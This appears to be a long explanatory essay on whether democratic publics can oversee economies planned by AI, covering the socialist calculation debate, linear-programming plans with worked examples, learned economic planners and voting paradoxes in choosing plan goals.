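# Can democratic publics meaningfully oversee economies planned by machine intelligence?

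## What it means to plan an economy by machine and to oversee it

In a planned economy, an authority decides what to produce, with which resources and for whom, and instructs producers to carry out those decisions. In a market economy, the same decisions emerge from many separate purchases and sales, and prices link one firm's choices to another's. Most countries mix the two. The Soviet Union came closest to a fully planned economy. Its planning committee, Gosplan, drew up output targets for state factories across the country, and citizens could not vote it out.

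An AI planner is a computer system that decides, or proposes for approval, what an economy should produce, with which resources and for whom. The definition includes systems that only make proposals, so a ministry that signs whatever its software proposes has an AI planner, even if it doesn't call it one.

Planning by machine comes in degrees. A retail chain that moves stock between its own warehouses by algorithm is already planning, since the warehouses do not sell to one another. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to central planning, describes a larger case. Grid operators in the United States collect offers from generators and bids from buyers for each location and hour, sometimes for every five minutes, and use an optimisation program to work out which plants should run. One computation thus coordinates a whole regional industry,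 though it uses figures that separate companies supply. National planning of investment alongside markets, as in China's five-year plans, is broader still. Under full central planning, the most extreme form, one system would settle the output of every mine, farm and clinic. *Max*, a thought experiment about whether AI could run the economy better than markets, considers this form.

No AI system plans a whole economy today. China's current five-year plan aims to bring AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to Contropiano's *Cina, socialismo e IA contro Occidente* (2026), a partisan Italian essay that treats the target as a vindication of planning. But widespread use of AI doesn't amount to planning by AI, since a factory that uses it to spot faulty parts still buys and sells on a market.

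### The socialist calculation debate

In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century over whether full central planning could work. *AI and Economic Calculation*, an essay by the economist Lynne Kiesling in Knowledge Problem, traces the debate to Vienna after the First World War, where Otto Neurath argued that the war had proved a government could plan a complex economy and that money might become unnecessary.

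Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), replied that such a government could not tell a good use of its resources from a wasteful one. He argued that people under socialism could still swap consumer goods, and gave the example of a music lover who gives up cinema tickets to hear more concerts. But machines, mines and steel would have no prices, because the community would own them all and never sell them. Suppose planners can build a bridge with much steel and little labour, or with little steel and much labour. Engineers can confirm that both bridges would stand, but to decide which one costs society less, planners have to add tonnes of steel to hours of work. Mises held that without prices they have no common unit for doing this.

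In the 1930s, Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, and Abba Lerner accepted that planners need prices but denied that the prices have to come from private trade. A planning board could announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to take it as given. The board would lower the price if steel piled up and raise it if orders went unfilled, continuing by trial and error until supply matched demand for every good. Economic theory already described ordinary markets this way, with an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices and corrects them, as Streetwise Professor explains, and the board would in effect take over that role.

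Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. He granted that finding the best plan would be a mathematical problem for someone who had all the facts about wants, resources and techniques, and that economists had already worked out the conditions such a plan must meet. But nobody has all the facts, because they are scattered among millions of people. Many are also small and short-lived, such as which lorry is coming back half empty or which machine jams in damp weather. Prices let people act on such facts without sharing them. In Hayek's example, when a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users of tin economise, though hardly any of them know why.

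Computers gave advocates of planning new hope. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that the CIA set up a special task force in response. Lange, in an essay published in 1967, called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In the early 1970s Chile's socialist government tried to put the idea into practice with Cybersyn, a project in which factories were to send production data to a central operations room. FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), a sceptical essay, describes the project. This history is less conclusive than either side tends to suggest. The Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off, as the IMF (2025) points out in its magazine, but the Soviet state never built Glushkov's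 network as he had designed it, and a military coup ended Cybersyn within about two years.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made the fullest case for planning an economy by computer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They observed that a table showing which products are used to make which others is mostly empty. A loaf of bread, for example, needs flour, yeast, an oven and some electricity, but almost nothing else directly. A computer can skip the blank entries and improve a rough answer in repeated passes, so the calculation is far smaller than it first looks. They would also have kept a market of sorts for consumer goods, so that planners could see what people chose and adjust output.

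Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, two economists in Hayek's tradition, argue that all this overlooks the main problem, which is that the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people trade. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length from their 2023 paper on the subject, *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. A firm learns its costs by producing and competing, and a buyer learns what she would give up for a coat when she sees one with a price on it. Assuming perfect knowledge and an unchanging world leaves out the problem that a planner has to solve. Knowledge Problem makes the same point by distinguishing computation, which works on data, from economic calculation, which weighs one use of a resource against what people would sacrifice for another.

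This is the hardest objection for any planner to answer. It applies most to new products and long-lived investments, where nobody has yet made the choice that the data would record. It applies much less to drinking water or flour, whose use hardly changes from month to month. It is also somewhat weaker against plans that keep shops and household budgets, as Lange's did, because people still reveal what they want by what they buy.

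### The revival of 2026

Artificial intelligence has revived the debate over economic planning. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible, and the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI might have changed the terms of Hayek's critique. On the left, Evgeny Morozov, in New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, and Aaron Benanav reopened the question with their own proposals. Other socialists oppose the idea. The sociologist Vivek Chibber rejects central planning outright, a position FEE welcomed in *The socialist who knew too much* (2026).

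In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, argued that AI could make a socialist economy workable in this century. He describes AI as a possible servant of the planned economy that many people dreamt of in the twentieth century, in an extract published in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). In a passage that Streetwise Professor quotes and attacks, he argues that AI would predict who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than market prices summarise that information.

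The replies were quick and mostly hostile, but the critics disagree about what is wrong. Valentin Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, bases his objection partly on the size of the problem. He cites an estimate by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer about 10.5 quintillion years. The estimate isn't decisive, because it assumes that the work grows roughly as the cube of the number of equations, as it does when every equation may involve every unknown. Cockshott and Cottrell argue that real economies are nothing like that. A planner also doesn't have to decide how much of each good every person receives if people have incomes and can choose what to buy.

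Boboc has a better argument, which he takes from Hayek: replacing markets destroys the process that generates the planner's inputs. Streetwise Professor applies this to Sandbu's proposal that AI collect prices from vast numbers of transactions. If AI allocates the resources, those transactions never happen. This seems right for full central planning, but a planner that kept consumer markets would still see what people buy. It would lose chiefly the trade in machines, materials and firms, which is where Mises originally located the problem. Streetwise Professor also stresses that much knowledge stays private inside organisations. Employees know things that their employers do not, and companies use elaborate pay and accounting schemes to draw some of it out. A planner would face the same problem on a larger scale.

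APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a commentary from a Dutch pension investor, concedes that AI may be able to solve the information problem of the present, such as how many shoes people need and who can make them most cheaply. But it argues that AI cannot collect information that nobody has yet created. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006, and demand for it became visible only after Apple took the risk of making one. According to the commentary, AI could also run experiments, but somebody would still have to choose which ideas to fund and which failures to abandon.

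Some of the scepticism comes from people who build or study AI. The company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that a centralised intelligence would face the same obstacle as a central planner, because people acquire productive knowledge through their work and hold it privately (*Wall Street Journal*, reproduced in DBx 2026). The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* draws on research on how language models work internally to argue that enthusiasts misunderstand what kind of knowledge these models hold.

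*The Economist* reported in August 2026 that people in China were debating "AI communism", a planned economy managed by AI instead of officials. According to *Коммунизм на открытом коде*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, neural networks would track purchases and stocks in real time and decide what to make and how much, which would prevent shortages and gluts and soften the effects of mass automation. Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, a Russian broadcaster's summary of the same report, attributes the idea to economists, some with links to state planning. Neither outlet mentions a government decision to try it, and Anton Sviridenko of Russia's Stolypin Institute told Kommersant that for now AI is helping to develop a market system.

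The idea predates the label. In 2018, Feng, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that AI under market control would produce an oligopoly of data billionaires, whereas China's socialist market economy could use AI to allocate resources rationally. In Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis reports a separate argument among Chinese Marxists that has little to do with calculation. They expect automation across all industries to make goods so cheap that exchange value fades away, and with it the pressure to accumulate capital. Varoufakis asks whether the state would hand over the gains or give rise to a parasitic elite that uses AI to enrich itself.

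### Why oversight is a separate question

Varoufakis's worry would stand even if Sandbu were entirely right. The calculation debate is about whether a plan can work. Oversight is the ability to set a planner's goals, see and judge what it does, and make it change, and a plan can work even if nobody outside a small circle has that ability. Vesti.ru notes in passing that the concentration of power in the state would be a serious danger even if AI could perform the market's computations. The same danger could arise without a socialist state. APG imagines a private AI monopolist that controls a large share of production and information, works closely with government, and arrives at something close to central planning through the free market.

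The public can also have full control of an economy that is badly planned. A town could vote on its bakery's output every week, publish all the figures and reverse any decision overnight, and still run out of bread on Saturdays. Full public control would not supply the knowledge that Hayek thought planners lack.

A Soviet example shows how planning and oversight can fail in different ways. According to Vesti.ru, the five-year plan for 1981–1985 provided for mass production of tinned seaweed, a cheap food that almost nobody wanted, and the tins ended up stacked in pyramids in shop displays. The planning failed because of poor information, while oversight failed because shoppers who could see the unwanted tins had no way to make Gosplan stop.

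AI makes the choice of goals especially important. Knowledge Problem quotes the scholar Stephen Phelan's remark that in every AI task so far, humans have told the machine what to care about. Kiesling uses the remark to argue against planning, because a machine that cares about nothing makes a poor entrepreneur. The remark also raises the political question of which humans set the goals. Kirill Pshinnik, the co-founder of an online university, told Kommersant that the main issue with an AI-run economy is who chooses its goals, its data and its criteria for success.

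### What oversight consists of

Suppose an AI planner proposes to move electricians and cement from hospital building to railways for two years. To oversee that decision, the public has six tasks. It has to set goals, in this case by deciding how much a shorter journey counts against a shorter wait for surgery, which the mathematics of planning then expresses in numbers. It has to learn enough about hospitals, railways and planning to form a view worth acting on. It has to understand this particular plan, including why the cement comes from hospitals rather than office blocks. It has to check that the figures are true and that the program did what its operators say it did. It has to control the resources, so that whoever holds the computers, data and cement answers to the public. Finally, it has to be able to force a change, so that if it orders work on the hospitals to resume, the work resumes.

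Not every citizen has to do all of this in person. Auditors can check figures for them, much as inspectors check aircraft for passengers. But doing one task well does not make up for leaving another undone. Citizens can only watch a plan they have no power to change, however well they understand it, and they may well make a plan worse if they change it without understanding it.

How much of this a democracy needs depends on the standard. Under the weak standard, the public must be able to remove those in charge. Voters need only notice that hospitals are getting worse and have somebody else to vote for. Existing democracies oversee central banks and armies in roughly this way. But a government can tell from a vote that people are unhappy, but not which part of the plan to change. And replacing a minister won't change the plan if the new one inherits the same system, goals and data and has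 no practical way to alter any of them.

The strong standard is that the public understands the plan well enough to direct and correct it. Citizens would choose between hospitals and railways knowing roughly what each costs, and would recognise mistakes and get them fixed before the next election. Most democracies fall far short of this with an ordinary budget, so it would be unfair to fault an AI planner merely for falling short too. There is still a reason to ask for more than the weak standard. In a market economy, a family that dislikes the government's housing policy can at least look for another landlord. Under full central planning, the planner decides what housing exists, so voting would have to replace much of the correction that customers now provide by going elsewhere.

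Three barriers make both standards hard for the public to meet, especially the strong one. Oversight seems to require specialist knowledge of economics, engineering and computing that few people have. Most citizens would live in epistemic dependence, relying on expert judgment they cannot check for themselves. But Hayek's argument implies that the planner is ignorant of some things too, since a nurse or a bus driver knows things about hospitals and roads that are missing from its data.

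Opacity, which means that an affected person cannot follow a system's workings or reasons, is a problem for experts too. Pshinnik gives a small example in Kommersant. Earlier versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave different answers in English and Chinese when asked whether certain territories belong to China. Someone who asked in only one language would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Similarly, shortages under a production plan might look like bad luck in each district, and only someone who could compare all the districts would see the pattern.

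The last barrier is concentrated control over computers, data and productive resources, whether by a state or a company. Education and transparency do not remove it, because an electorate could understand the plan and read the entire program, yet still find that the only machines able to run an alternative belong to the organisation it wants to replace.

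## How a computed plan is made and where human choices enter

An economic plan is a list of quantities, one for each good. Planners list the goods and resources, record how much of each resource a unit of each good uses, write down the limits, choose an aim, solve for the quantities, send targets to producers and compare the results with the plan. Gosplan's staff did all this by hand for the part of the Soviet economy that they planned, and it took them months of going back and forth, according to *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024). A computer can take over solving for the quantities, but people still make most of the decisions in the other steps, including some that look too technical to vote on.

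### From recipes to quantities

An input-output table records what goes into what. Each column is a recipe for one good. In an example from Samothrakis, a cake takes half a kilogram of sugar, two kilograms of flour, three eggs, some butter, an oven and two hours of work. The economist Wassily Leontief turned such tables into an equation:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of total outputs, A is the table of recipes, and d is final demand, meaning what is left for households and other end users. Ax is what industries use up in supplying one another.

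Suppose an economy makes only electricity and steel. A unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity, and a unit of electricity takes a tenth of a unit of steel. Final users want 90 units of electricity and 10 of steel. Making exactly those amounts would leave them short, because production itself uses up 5 units of electricity and 9 of steel, and making those inputs takes still more. Each extra round is smaller than the last, and the totals settle at 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. They settle because this economy makes more of its goods than it uses up in production. Fernández Salguero (2026) explains in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that this requires the largest eigenvalue of A, the matrix of inputs needed per unit of output, to be below 1.

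Once somebody has supplied d, the equation leaves nothing to choose, which is also its weakness. If the country has too few workers to make 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel, the equation does not determine who should get less.

### Choosing among possible plans

Linear programming deals with that problem. Its general form is:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to bᵢ₁x₁ + bᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢₙxₙ ≤ rᵢ for every resource i, with no x below zero.

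The first line is the objective, the quantity the planner must maximize. Each w is a weight that sets how much one goal counts against another. The second line holds the constraints, the limits the plan must respect. Here bᵢⱼ is the amount of resource i that a unit of good j uses, and rᵢ is the amount of that resource available. A full plan would add Leontief's balances as constraints, so that every industry got its inputs.

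A hypothetical town produces food, F, in tonnes, and housing, H, in flats. It has 100 units of labour and 150 of energy. A tonne of food takes 1 unit of labour and 3 of energy, and a flat takes 2 of labour and 1 of energy. The constraints are therefore F + 2H ≤ 100 and 3F + H ≤ 150. If a tonne and a flat count equally, the objective is F + H.

In a linear programme, at least one of the best plans always lies at a corner of the set of possible plans. The town's set has four corners. Producing nothing scores 0, producing only food (50 tonnes) scores 50, and producing only flats (50 of them) also scores 50. The fourth corner, where labour and energy both run out (F = 40, H = 30), scores 70, so the best plan is 40 tonnes of food and 30 flats.

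The solution also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, which is the amount by which the objective would improve with one more unit of that resource. With 101 units of labour, the best plan would be 39.8 tonnes and 30.6 flats, a total of 70.4, so the shadow price of labour is 0.4. The same calculation for energy gives 0.2. Fernández Salguero credits the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with showing that shadow prices can serve as accounting prices in a plan.

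Shadow prices partly answer Mises, who held that planners without markets had no common unit for adding steel to labour. Suppose an engineer in the town proposes a flat that takes 1 unit of labour and 4 of energy. At the shadow prices it costs 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 that a flat is worth, so the town should refuse. But the prices depend on the weights, which someone must choose before a planner can calculate whether a proposal is wasteful. If the town cared so little about food that it built only flats, it would have energy to spare. The shadow price of energy would then be zero and that of labour 0.5, so the same flat would cost only 0.5 and the town should accept it.

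A very small change in a weight can decide which plan is chosen. If the weight on housing is 1 and the weight on food is 0.51, the plan of 40 tonnes of food and 30 flats scores 50.4 and beats the plan of 50 flats and no food, which scores 50. If the weight on food is 0.49, the first plan scores 49.6 and loses. A change of 0.02 in one weight therefore cuts the town's food production from 40 tonnes to none. At 0.5 the two plans tie, along with every mixture of them, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

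Large changes in the weights, on the other hand, can have no effect. The best plan stays at 40 tonnes of food and 30 flats for any food weight between 0.5 and 3, so if citizens voted to double the weight from 1 to 2, the plan would not change. In an economy with thousands of goods, each jump would probably matter less to the whole, but there would be many more thresholds, and nobody would know where they were without testing. Planners can smooth the jumps by counting each extra tonne of food a little less than the one before, but then somebody has to choose how quickly its value falls.

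### How large a plan a computer can solve

Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, solved Leontief's equation for imaginary economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods, in which each good needed between 500 and 2,000 others. Every run took well under 20 seconds on one desktop processor.

Later work has solved much larger problems using full linear programmes, which are harder than Leontief's equation. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved an artificial problem with 13.6 billion variables in about 32 minutes, using 76 graphics processors. They solved a supply-chain problem with 201 million variables in less than three minutes on a single processor. These times exclude preparing the data. The largest problem was also very sparse, with about three entries in its table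 for each variable, whereas Samothrakis assumed hundreds of inputs per good. The same software failed on a heat-source problem with only 32 million variables, so size isn't the only source of difficulty. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a plan is impossible merely because it has too many equations.

A better objection is that some decisions are all-or-nothing. Linear programming assumes that everything is divisible and that twice the output takes twice the inputs. Suppose the town can build flats only if it first spends 30 units of labour on a brickworks. The planner now has to find the best plan with the brickworks and the best plan without it, then compare them. The best plan with it is 46 tonnes and 12 flats, a total of 58, compared with 50 tonnes and no flats without it. Thirty such yes-or-no decisions produce more than a billion combinations.

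*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) bases its case against planning partly on this point. Fixed costs and increasing returns are typical of the industries that a plan most needs to get right, and they turn the task into integer programming, for which no known method is fast in every case. Goods whose value depends on uncertain events make the problem even larger. The paper concludes that planners could not solve a realistic problem exactly before their data went stale, assuming that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have no fast general solution. But a good plan may be enough, and firms that decide whether to build a brickworks don't find the perfect answer either. If planners settle for less than the best plan, somebody has to decide when to stop searching and which simplifications to accept.

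### Sending out targets and reading the results

In the scheme Samothrakis proposed in 2020, each production unit receives a target every day and reports what happened the day before. Managers answer questions such as how much milk they need for one, two and three pounds of cheese, so that the recipes can change with the scale of production. Citizens report what they used and what they expect to need. The computer makes a new plan every night. The scheme covers only basic goods, leaves scarce ones to the market, and assumes that everyone wants to cooperate.

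In his 2024 article, Samothrakis is much less hopeful. A factory ordered to make a hundred loaves has a strong incentive to cut corners on quality. If the planner responds with detailed specifications, the cheating becomes more sophisticated and the bureaucracy grows. He also retells a story from the film-maker Adam Curtis about a woman who had worked at Gosplan. Its computers predicted that people wanted stacked heels, but by the time the factories received their instructions, stacked heels had gone out of fashion.

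Samothrakis's main criticism, like APG's point about the iPhone, concerns novelty. A planner that is still optimizing the 2023 input-output table in 2030 will have perfected the 2023 economy without adding anything new. *AI, analogy, innovation, and commodity power in Spyros Samothrakis' recent contributions*, a reply to the article, objects that he treats earlier planning models as if they had no place for innovation. Samothrakis acknowledges that several of these models assign innovation to councils or committees, but he calls such proposals afterthoughts. Either way, a new product enters the plan only when somebody adds a column to the table, so whoever can add columns partly decides what the economy can become.

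### A planner against simulated markets

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero published a simulation that tests a planner against markets. Each simulated economy has 150 industries, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. The planner works from demand figures with an average error of about 3%, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, prices rise when goods run short and firms respond to expected profit over ten rounds. A second version of the market, the "meta-market", has steadier prices and more protection against shortages. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, from unmet essential needs to administrative costs.

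The planner beat both markets in all fifteen worlds. In the ten main worlds its average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. It won under all 25 sets of weights that the program drew at random for the eleven losses. A search for conditions that would make it lose found none, and it won in 100 more worlds.

Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning works better, and lists design choices in the program that favoured the planner:

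- The planner used the table of recipes, while firms neither used it nor bought inputs from one another.
- In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all, because the program scattered 140 firms at random and allowed no new ones to enter.
- The planner's violations of people's rights counted as zero whatever it did.
- The worlds reserved for the final test mostly came from the same families as the earlier ones.
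- The test of whether people would report their needs honestly relied on a heavy penalty for lying, and did not implement the established truth-telling mechanism that its label suggested.

One result shows how much such choices matter. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market. But the program contained a rule that raised the planner's supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, and Fernández Salguero attributes the gap to that rule. The program also gave the market no reserves, rationing or emergency purchases. Some choices helped the market, which got part of its supply free, but modelling its industry without firms put it at a serious disadvantage. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence about whether planning works better than markets.

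The program is more useful as a lesson in oversight. It finishes by printing 44 checks, all of which came out true. Some tested a calculated result, but others were true only because somebody had typed "true" into the code, and a citizen reading the list could not tell which were which. The weights raise a similar problem. Fernández Salguero points out that the program adds up losses on scales that nobody has calibrated against each other, and that a weighted sum lets a large enough gain in output make up for violations of rights. He suggests treating rights as a constraint instead, by discarding any plan that breaches a basic right before comparing the rest.

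### Planners that learn from training

He could find these faults because people had written down the planner's rules. An explicit planner has its goals and limits written into its program, as in the food and housing example. A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. People choose a score, the system tries many actions on past data or in a simulation, and the training process adjusts the system's internal numbers until the scores improve. People don't write the resulting rules and can't simply read them off.

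Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, already uses a learned planner to restock goods. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the planner managed replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network uses facts such as season, promotions and delivery time to set a target for total stock. The order is that target minus the stock already in the warehouse or on its way. The researchers imposed this formula partly because it makes the orders easier to interpret and prevents obvious blunders, such as a large order for a full warehouse.

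People still chose what the network should aim for. The textbook objective sets one penalty for each sale lost to an empty shelf and another for each leftover item, but a shop cannot observe the sales it lost. Alibaba instead uses a weighted mix of how often a product runs out and how long stock sits in the warehouse, both of which it can measure. Staff can adjust the weights. The planner's training data also combine records with staff estimates of the demand missed on days when a product sold out, based on the time it ran out.

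Learned planners for public policy remain experiments. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained one to set income taxes in a simulated world where four or ten computer agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The researchers chose two objectives for it, average well-being with extra weight for people on low incomes, and equality multiplied by productivity. With four agents, the planner improved on a well-known tax formula by more than 8% on the first objective and more than 12% on the second. The ranking of the older tax systems also depended on the objective, as the formula always beat a schedule modelled on United States federal taxes on the first but often lost to it on the second.

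In the four-agent world, the planner set its highest tax rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above them. Zheng and colleagues write that no intuitive explanation of the schedules is possible. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned policy-makers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's success depends on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. The agents shifted income from one year to the next to lower their taxes, but they had no way to hide income.

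A planner built on a language model takes its instructions in ordinary sentences, and these matter as much as weights. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to set taxes for up to 100 simulated workers. It reached about 85% of the best attainable welfare with its full instructions, but 63% when the researchers removed a sentence telling it to settle on the best schedule found so far. Welfare also rose from 62% to 90% of the best attainable level as they lengthened the tax year from 8 steps to 128, although the runs with short years had far fewer steps in total. Someone who inspected only the welfare formula would have missed both the instruction and the length of the tax year.

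A network can also be trained to win people's approval directly. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment, *Democratic AI*, in which a network learned to share out a common fund in a way that would win players' votes. Its method was more popular than several that the researchers had devised. The researchers still chose to recruit players on a crowdsourcing platform and to count votes by simple majority. They also gave the network no memory, which made its method weaker but easier to describe.

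### The points where a person chooses

The example of the town's food and flats shows how such choices can affect a plan. Each row below changes one decision from the starting plan, except the row on limits, which also uses the lower food weight.

| Somebody decides | Food (tonnes) | Flats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point: a tonne and a flat count equally | 40 | 30 |
| Weights: a tonne counts 0.49 | 0 | 50 |
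| Form of the objective: raise whichever output is smaller | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Categories: count food in quarter-tonnes, each equal to a flat | 50 | 0 |
| Data: builders report 3 units of labour per flat, not 2 | 43.75 | 18.75 |
| Limits: a tonne counts 0.49, but food may not fall below 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Time horizon: plan for two years and build a power station | 44, then 60 | 18, then 20 |
| Exceptions: reserve 20 units of energy for the army | 32 | 34 |

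The row on categories is probably the easiest to overlook. Even with equal weights, the choice of units can change the plan. If a planner records food in quarter-tonnes, it counts each tonne four times, and the plan no longer includes any flats. The way goods are grouped can also change the plan. If the table has one entry for "housing", the planner can meet its target with studio flats and leave families without homes.

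When builders overstate the labour a flat needs, they get a lower target and nearly 19 units of labour they don't have to use, yet the plan still looks consistent on paper. Somebody therefore has to decide whose figures to accept and how often to check them. If Hayek was right, some of the most useful facts will never reach the planner.

A limit can protect people more reliably than a weight. The minimum of 20 tonnes prevents the collapse in food production that the weight of 0.49 would cause, and it lowers the score only from 50 to 49.8. But someone has to choose the minimums, and if there are too many, there may be no plan that meets them all.

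In the row on the time horizon, the power station takes 20 units of labour in the first year and supplies 50 more units of energy in the second. A planner with a one-year horizon will never build it, because building it lowers the score by 8 points and returns nothing within the year. Over two years it returns 10 points and is worth building. Samothrakis found a more severe case in a simulated village whose stocks sometimes vanished at random. When the villagers consumed too much and invested too little, production collapsed and never recovered. People too young to vote would bear much of the harm from a choice to invest too little.

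Exceptions can have unintended effects. Reserving energy for the army cuts food by 8 tonnes and raises housing by 4 flats, because food takes more energy to produce than housing and the workers who leave the farms can build flats instead. A resident who noticed more flats and less food would have little reason to connect these changes to the army's energy use.

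## How the public can set a plan's goals

The public can instruct an AI planner in three ways. It can vote on how much weight each goal gets in the planner's objective, vote on limits every plan must stay within, or choose among plan variants, which are complete, workable plans the planner has already calculated. The method matters because people who agree with a goal may still oppose the timetable or building programme for achieving it.

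### Weights, limits and complete plans

With only two goods, a vote on weights is easy to organise. Each resident of the town that makes food and flats writes down how many flats a tonne of food is worth, and the planner uses the median, the middle answer when all are ranked by size. Exaggerating achieves little, since a resident whose answer is already above the median can't raise the median by writing a bigger number. But residents can't predict how their answers will affect production, because a small change in the weight can end food production and a large one can have no effect.

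Setting each goal's weight by the median can fail with only three goals. Suppose a third of the residents give all their points to hospitals, a third to railways and a third to housing. Each programme then gets nothing from two thirds of residents, so every median is zero and the planner has nothing to maximise. An average would give each programme a third of the weight, but it would also reward exaggeration. Someone who wants half the points to go to hospitals, and expects others to give less, does best by giving hospitals everything.

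Even the people who build such systems may not know how much the weights matter. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a project in a large American school district, where the team took weights from a survey. Its stated limitations include that the team did not fully explore how those weights affected the result.

A weight can also take the form of a tax. In *Max*, Edward Parson prefers a planner that keeps markets running and adds taxes or subsidies wherever prices leave out a cost or benefit to society. Citizens could then vote on how much to charge for a tonne of carbon, which legislatures already debate. Parson still counts the definition of social welfare, and its compatibility with democratic control, among the challenges such a system would face.

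Limits are probably closer to how people think. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for optimisation, gives the example of a parent who thinks "my kid's school shouldn't start before 8:30". A parent can hold that view without knowing anything about bus routes, and can easily see afterwards whether the plan kept to it.

But a set of limits can pass by majority vote and still be impossible to meet. Suppose the town votes separately on three proposals: to produce at least 40 tonnes of food, to build at least 30 flats, and to reserve 20 units of energy for the hospital. One resident supports the limits on food and flats, another supports those on food and the hospital, and a third supports those on flats and the hospital. Each resident's choice is workable, because the town can meet any two of the limits. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but meeting all three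 would take 170 units of energy, and the town has 150.

Philosophers call this kind of result a discursive dilemma. A planner can detect the conflict immediately, but someone still has to decide which limit to relax. If the staff decide quietly, they have overruled a majority vote.

Plan variants avoid the problem, since every plan on offer is workable. The town's planner might offer 40 tonnes of food and 30 flats, 20 tonnes and 40 flats, or 50 tonnes and no flats. Voters don't need to think about weights, although their choice implies some. A majority that picks 40 tonnes and 30 flats acts as if a tonne of food were worth between half a flat and three flats.

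The drawback is that voters can choose only from the plans they are offered. Planning staff who dislike railways could offer a single plan with new railways and make sure that it also closes hospitals. Fast computers weaken that power somewhat, because any group that collected enough signatures could submit its own limits and have the planner calculate the best plan that meets them, which would be added to the options.

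### When majorities go in circles

Choosing among complete plans can fail even when everyone fully understands them. Suppose three groups of equal size each care about a different programme, and the planner offers three ways to divide 100 units of investment.

| | Hospitals | Railways | Housing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Plan C | 40 | 0 | 60 |

In a vote between A and B, B wins by two to one. The hospital group prefers A, but the railway group gets 60 under B instead of 40, and the housing group gets 40 instead of nothing. C then beats B, because the housing group gets 60 instead of 40 and the hospital group gets 40 instead of nothing. But A beats C, because the hospital group gets 60 instead of 40 and the railway group gets 40 instead of nothing. Whichever plan the country adopts, two thirds of its people would rather have one of the others.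 The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winning plan by leaving it out of the first vote. If the first vote is between A and B, B wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, C wins and then loses to A.

An even split, the obvious compromise, loses to all three plans, because each of them gives two groups more than a third. Any division can be outvoted, because whenever a programme receives something, the other two groups will vote to cut it to nothing and share the proceeds.

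In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of counting rankings would not remove the difficulty. He considered every rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without circles, and asked for four properties:

- The rule works for any rankings that voters might hold.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
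- The collective order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule that always yields a ranking has all four properties. Majority voting on each pair of options has them, but it can produce circles. The theorem does not imply that circles are common, and the political scientist Gerry Mackie concluded in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that almost none of the best-known historical examples held up. But dividing a fixed budget among groups with opposed interests is about the worst case for circles, and much of economic planning consists of that.

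One way to avoid this problem is to vote on questions whose options lie along a line. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. What share of national output to invest is one such question. But an economic plan involves many of them, and if the public votes on each separately, the results may clash as the town's three limits did.

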